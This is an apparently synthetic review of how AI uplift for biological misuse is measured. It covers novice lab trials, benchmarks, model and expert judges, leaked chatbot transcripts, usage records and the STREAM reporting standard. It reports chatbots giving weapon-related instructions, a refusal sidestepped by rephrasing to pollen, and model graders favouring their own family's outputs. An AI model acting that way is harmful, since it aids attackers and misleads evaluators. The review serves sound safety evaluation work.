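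Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, that training materials are widely available, and that many procedures tolerate some mistakes. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year.

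Many scientists and historians of weapons programmes think that practical skill is a much stronger barrier. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper adds that people can't learn from a textbook how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that beginners can't recognise a model's bad advice, which is another reason to expect them to struggle. Her warning fits what happened in the DNA task.

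The figures for degrees and competitions are weaker evidence than they look, because students have teachers, colleagues and often several years to learn. The figures also describe basic competence, so they don't contradict the estimate of 30,000 that Peppin and colleagues cited, which was for people with the skills and access needed for an attack.

The Active Site trial is more relevant because the participants worked alone, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of the participants without models kept human cells alive and growing, though researchers had expected this to be hard to learn without a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either group completed the DNA task or the virus task. The reanalysis shows that many failures in the DNA task began with a wrong choice rather than poor manual technique.

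Jia and her co-authors agree with their critics that expert judgment takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether someone needs it to cause serious harm. A trial with harmless materials can't settle this, because the answer depends on the weapon, and publishing a detailed answer would itself be an information hazard. The SecureBio reanalysis is not fully independent support for the SecureBio argument, because Nelly Mak is an author of both.

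### A three-day trial with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024.

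On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the procedure, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts offered help to anyone who was stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without expert help. Participants could make a second attempt, but the totals after it are hard to interpret because the paper reports three successes in the internet-only group, while its description adds up to two.

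The researchers' observations are more useful than the success rates. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants also found video and audio distracting and mostly went back to reading. o1 seemed to fix the button problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

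Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on describing how a model helps instead of aiming for statistical significance, because participants vary widely and large trials are hard to run. Description revealed the red-button problem, which a success rate would have hidden. But it can't replace a comparison of success rates, because a model can visibly help people in many ways without increasing the number who finish.

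### No laboratory result yet from 2026 models

No trial appears to have reported how well novices do in a laboratory using models from 2026. In May 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in the year. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the paper on the first trial, told the newspaper that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. The newspaper added that models will probably have improved again by the time the group publishes its results.

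METR published Righetti's proposal to run such trials about twice a year, to check whether quicker tests of each new model predict what people can do with it. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which he compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. He thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. A fixed schedule would suit models that a company can later withdraw or restrict, but the developer of an open model can't recall it if a trial finds a problem six months after release.

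The Hindustan Times reports that biologists with PhDs who used two newer Anthropic models, Mythos and Opus, worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. Every plan still contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

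*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) also tested models alone, on 20 everyday decisions from the records of real laboratories. The models received the evidence available at the time and had to say what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Gamow Labs, the company that built the test, ran each model only once per task and treated the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, even though another choice might have worked as well.

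OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a similar test with 100 routine tasks. The test uses raw experimental data because charts and images from scientific papers may not show how ambiguous real results can be. A novice's photograph of a failed experiment is likely to be at least as ambiguous. Better scores on such tests would make it more plausible that a model can give useful advice at the bench, but the tests don't involve a person trying to follow that advice.

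### How the three findings fit together

Models score highly on biology tests and greatly improve novices' answers on computer tasks, but they have not produced a significant gain in the laboratory. Differences in model quality can't fully explain this gap. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues used models from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times the controls'.

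| Task | With models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test, o3 answering alone | 44% | 22% for virologists |
| Virology test, novices answering | 28% | 5% for novices without models |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% for novices without models |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5% | 7% for novices without models |

More has to go right in each row than in the one before. In the first row, an expert has already described the problem in the right terms, and the model only has to answer. In the second, a novice has to ask the questions and decide whether to trust the answers, and novices using models scored well below o3 alone. At the bench, the novice also has to carry out the advice over days or weeks, and has to do the core tasks three times.

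The choice of questions also affects how much a model appears to help. SecureBio's virology test leaves out anything a non-expert could find by searching the web, so novices without a model were almost certain to do badly on it. A real project includes many problems that people can solve with a search engine or a video, and a model helps much less with those. The people without models did far better at keeping cells alive than they would have on a test that left out everything they could look up online.

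Laboratory work also depends on a few decisions that can make all the later steps fail if they are wrong, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses only one mark. In the DNA task, a participant who made one wrong choice of pieces could not succeed until they noticed and corrected it. A model could therefore give good advice on most steps without changing the final success rate. This is consistent with the trial, where the group with models was ahead on every step of the DNA task except the last.

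Some of the contrast is due to chance, because a trial with nine successes can show "no significant gain" even when there is one. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, since even the upper end of the trial's interval, 2.62, is below the roughly three-and-a-half-fold gain on the computer tasks.

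## Who judges the outputs, and how far judges agree

A laboratory trial can produce an observable result, such as whether cells are alive. When a dangerous answer can't be tested safely, a judge has to read it and rate how dangerous it is. The rating depends on the judge's instructions and on whether the judge is a specialist, a layperson or another model.

### What a scoring guide has to separate

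A scoring guide for dangerous outputs needs at least three separate scores. Severity is how bad the result would be if the plan worked. Feasibility is how easily a specified kind of person could carry out the steps with their skill, money and time. Technical soundness is whether the steps, done properly, would produce the result. Graders should assume the plan would work when they score severity, to avoid marking it down twice for the same technical mistake.

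Novelty and controversy should each have a separate column and not count toward any total. The novelty column should record whom the content is new to. The controversy column records how much different people's ratings vary, so it needs more than one grader. The grading guide also has to describe what each point on a scale means, or graders who agree about an output will give it different scores.

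Suppose some pranksters want to stop a church clock from striking midnight on New Year's Eve, and a village committee scores two plans from 1 to 5. The first plan is to unhook the pendulum, which anyone could do in a minute. It wouldn't work, because an electric motor drives the clock and the pendulum is only for show, but if it did, the clock would be stopped for weeks. The second plan is to switch off the bell from the vestry, which the vicar usually locks. That would certainly silence the bell, but only until someone switched it back on in the morning.

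| Plan | Severity | Feasibility | Soundness | Average | Novelty | Controversy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhook the pendulum | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 | New to the village | Villagers split over whether it is vandalism |
| Switch off the bell | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.7 | An old trick | Almost nobody minds |

The two plans have the same average score, although only the second can silence the bell. The geometric mean, which RAND's researchers used for attack plans, gives 2.9 for the first and 3.4 for the second. This ranks them correctly but still gives the useless plan a middling score. If the committee also scored novelty and controversy, and gave the first plan a 5 for each and the second a 1, the averages across all five scores would be 4.2 and 2.6, and the useless plan would seem much more dangerous. It is safer to check the soundness score first, because a plan that cannot work will not cause the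 intended harm, whatever its other scores.

### Three models score the same proposals

*Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared three models as judges. GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one harmful research proposal from each of 51 papers on language technology, 153 in total. Each model then scored all the proposals, including its own, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility of misuse and technical soundness. The overall score is the average of these three scores, and the table gives its mean for each judge and writer.

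| Judge | Proposals by GPT-4.1 | Proposals by Grok-3 | Proposals by Gemini 2.5 Pro | All proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 | 4.42 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 | 4.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 | 3.66 |

The strictest and most lenient judges differed by 0.76 points on average, while the three writers' scores, averaged across judges, differed by only 0.11. The choice of judge therefore affected the scores nearly seven times as much as the choice of writer. If one company had used GPT-4.1 to score its model's proposals and another had used Gemini, the first company's model would have looked more dangerous mainly because of the judge.

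A constant difference between judges would be easy to correct. But GPT-4.1 also gave its own proposals similar scores. The lowest was 4.33, which was also the median, so at least 26 of the 51 got exactly that score. Gemini's scores for the same proposals ranged from 2.67 to 4.67. Hashemi and colleagues report each judge's averages and spread, but not whether the judges rated the same proposals worst, which would matter more to a safety team with time to read only a few.

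The three judges, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, agreed most on harmfulness, probably because a proposal states its purpose openly, whereas a judge has to check the details to assess soundness. This agreement is less impressive given that every proposal was meant to be harmful, so the judges could agree by giving nearly all of them high scores. Gemini gave lower feasibility scores than the other two, and GPT-4.1 gave higher soundness scores. One proposal left out the name of its dataset. Grok-3 and Gemini flagged the omission, but GPT-4.1 recorded the dataset as present.

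Hashemi and colleagues also see signs that models favour their own proposals, but their average scores offer little support for this. GPT-4.1 scored its own proposals no higher than Grok-3's and lower than Gemini's.

The study concludes that human evaluation is essential. No people scored the proposals, so it doesn't show whether human judges would have agreed more closely or which model was most accurate. Nobody carried out the proposals either, so the feasibility scores are untested predictions. The scoring guide also partly rewarded form, because a proposal could gain credit for soundness by including a section on risks and how to reduce them. Still, judges that disagree this much can't all be right, so a developer who relies on one of them needs some outside check.

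### Model judges against expert judges

How well a model can replace a human judge depends on what is being judged. Automated judges recognised refusals reliably in the Oversight Board's study but often missed false facts in the VENOM test. Models are therefore better suited to sorting thousands of answers by refusal or level of detail than to deciding which detailed answers would work.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that model graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. It recommends that evaluators compare a model grader with human experts or another grader and publish a measure of agreement.

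How reliable a judge appears depends on how agreement is measured. Suppose experts find ten dangerous answers among 100, and a model judge labels all 100 harmless. The model agrees with the experts 90% of the time but misses every dangerous answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be slightly below zero.

Experts are not a perfect standard either. McCaslin and colleagues cite a study of information security specialists in which agreement was especially poor when only a few took part. A majority vote among experts can also overrule the one who spotted a fatal error. Amazon reduced some of these problems by scoring attack plans blind and bringing in an extra expert for disputed ratings.

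### Transcripts from biosecurity experts

Expert opinions in the news rarely come with such controls. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (Dance, New York Times, April 2026) drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared. The newspaper showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, according to The Star's reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

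Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and rebuild, though he worried about experienced attackers.

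These views conflict less than they seem to, because Hanke was describing the quality of the ideas, Kuhn their value to a skilled person, and Palacios an unskilled person's chances of success. If all three had scored feasibility separately for beginners and trained biologists, readers could have seen whether they disagreed.

One of the conversations shows why an expert's judgment is hard to reduce to a label. A scientist in the Midwest received 8,000 words of instructions from Google's Deep Research. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone with malicious intent. A trained reader might correct an error that would stop a beginner, so the usefulness of a flawed text can depend on who reads it.

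In the second example, ChatGPT declined to model how biological material would spread through the air, then modelled it for pollen. A grader who stopped reading at the refusal would have missed the answer, and one who read on would have to decide whether to score it by the risk from pollen, which is very small, or by what a reader could learn from the method. OpenAI said that the example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

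The companies gave broadly the same reply about the other transcripts. According to a summary by SFist, a San Francisco news site, they said the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Google said its own biologists had reached that view after reviewing conversations with an earlier Gemini model. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from "what they'd need to act".

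Sanderford's distinction is right in principle, but the companies offered no test of whether these answers would fail, and they have a commercial interest in how the answers are judged. Public information can still give a particular user uplift. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. A company might reasonably do that as a precaution, so it isn't an admission that the old answers were dangerous.

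A transcript is good evidence that a model gave a specific answer at least once, and specialists can check whether that answer is sound. But the transcript doesn't show how often the model answers that way, because an expert who shares five alarming conversations may have held six or 600. It also doesn't show what a beginner would get, since the expert knew which questions to ask and could recognise a useful reply. A company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test an unreleased chatbot, and he said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. That suggests a benefit beyond ordinary search, but nobody measured how much the chatbot would have helped someone else.

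### Records of real users

Users choose their own questions, so usage records avoid some of the selection in experts' transcripts. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation, published on 25 July 2026, which reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. According to OpenAI, most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*).

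Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. That judgment concerns the soundness of the answers, not who could use them. Different judges assessed feasibility, claiming that a high school biology student could follow some of the answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* and Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of the investigation, both attribute this claim to OpenAI employees. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* attributes both judgments to the outside experts, which makes the case look stronger than it was. The accounts also don't specify how many answers "some" means, or whether the experts used a common scale.

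Antena 3 reports that ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If these users had sent 10,000 prompts in total, that would be one for every 250,000 prompts ChatGPT handles in a day. Such requests are evidently rare, but even a rare request can matter if the potential harm is severe enough. The count includes only the users OpenAI knew about.

The records are weak evidence of what users intended. According to Antena 3, one user who had received instructions for a poison later said they planned to kill their parents. Other people may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. The Journal's sources could not tell whether similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok were real attempts or tests. OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT accounts but did not notify the authorities, which it says it does when it sees an imminent and credible risk. A suspended account doesn't show whether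 its owner gave up, found the information elsewhere or tried to use it.

Even proof that someone used a model maliciously does not show how much uplift it gave them. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in August 2025 and accused him of planning a poison attack. An investigator told the New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had asked for information already available online. Both statements could be true, and neither shows what he would have managed with a library and an ordinary search engine. Similarly, members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping. Pearl argues that a reputable book on motorcycles would probably have helped them too.

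Researchers could add a baseline to such records by giving the users' questions to people with similar training and letting them search for a fixed time without a model. Experts would then score these answers mixed with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. If the two sets scored equally well, the "deadly accurate" answers, though accurate, would add little for people willing to search that long. If ChatGPT's scored much higher, the defence that the information was public would be much weaker. Researchers would need to run this test in a secure setting because the collected answers would be hazardous.

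### Secrecy and the STREAM standard

Outsiders often can't check an expert's alarm or a company's reassurance against the full text, because details are withheld as a sensible precaution. The New York Times left out the names of pathogens and other details at Relman's request, and a confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied several transcripts but considered others too dangerous to share.

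Developers' own assessments pose the same problem. According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. The change might reflect better evidence or a looser judgment. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI tested the model.

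McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The kind of attacker, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example question with an answer |
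| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how closely graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and how testers drew out its best performance |
| Results | Typical scores, the uncertainty in them, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | How well people did and who they were, or another comparison with a reason for using it |
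| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it |

The grading criteria address the problem that Hashemi and colleagues found. A developer who uses human graders should report their qualifications, how many there were, whether they knew who had written each answer, and how they settled disagreements. A developer who uses a model as the grader should identify it, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its grades with experts' grades.

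STREAM gives developers two ways to report test examples that are too sensitive to publish in full. A developer can black out the sensitive parts. One of the standard's invented samples leaves out the protocol but gives the number of steps, their approximate length, and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. A reader can then judge what kind of task it was without learning how to do it. If even that would reveal too much, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

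*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts 23 criteria rather than 28, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and model graders. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

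The omissions could change how a reader understood a result. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct option per question. On the harder version that SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version didn't show o3's improvement, and the report didn't explain how the format might affect the scores.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons was unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only the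 recall of facts.

All three reports came out before the STREAM standard, so the gaps do not mean that the companies broke a commitment to follow it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, and thought that reporting in general was improving. The three assessors also helped write STREAM, so they are not independent judges of its value. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, and for most tests two of them scored the report separately before comparing their scores.

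STREAM measures the quality of a report, not the safety of a model. A developer could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test, though outsiders would be more likely to notice the flaws. The first version covers only benchmarks, not uplift trials or conversations like Relman's. When a developer relies on an outside body's statement, the public still can't see the evidence and has to trust that the body had the expertise to judge it and the freedom to object.
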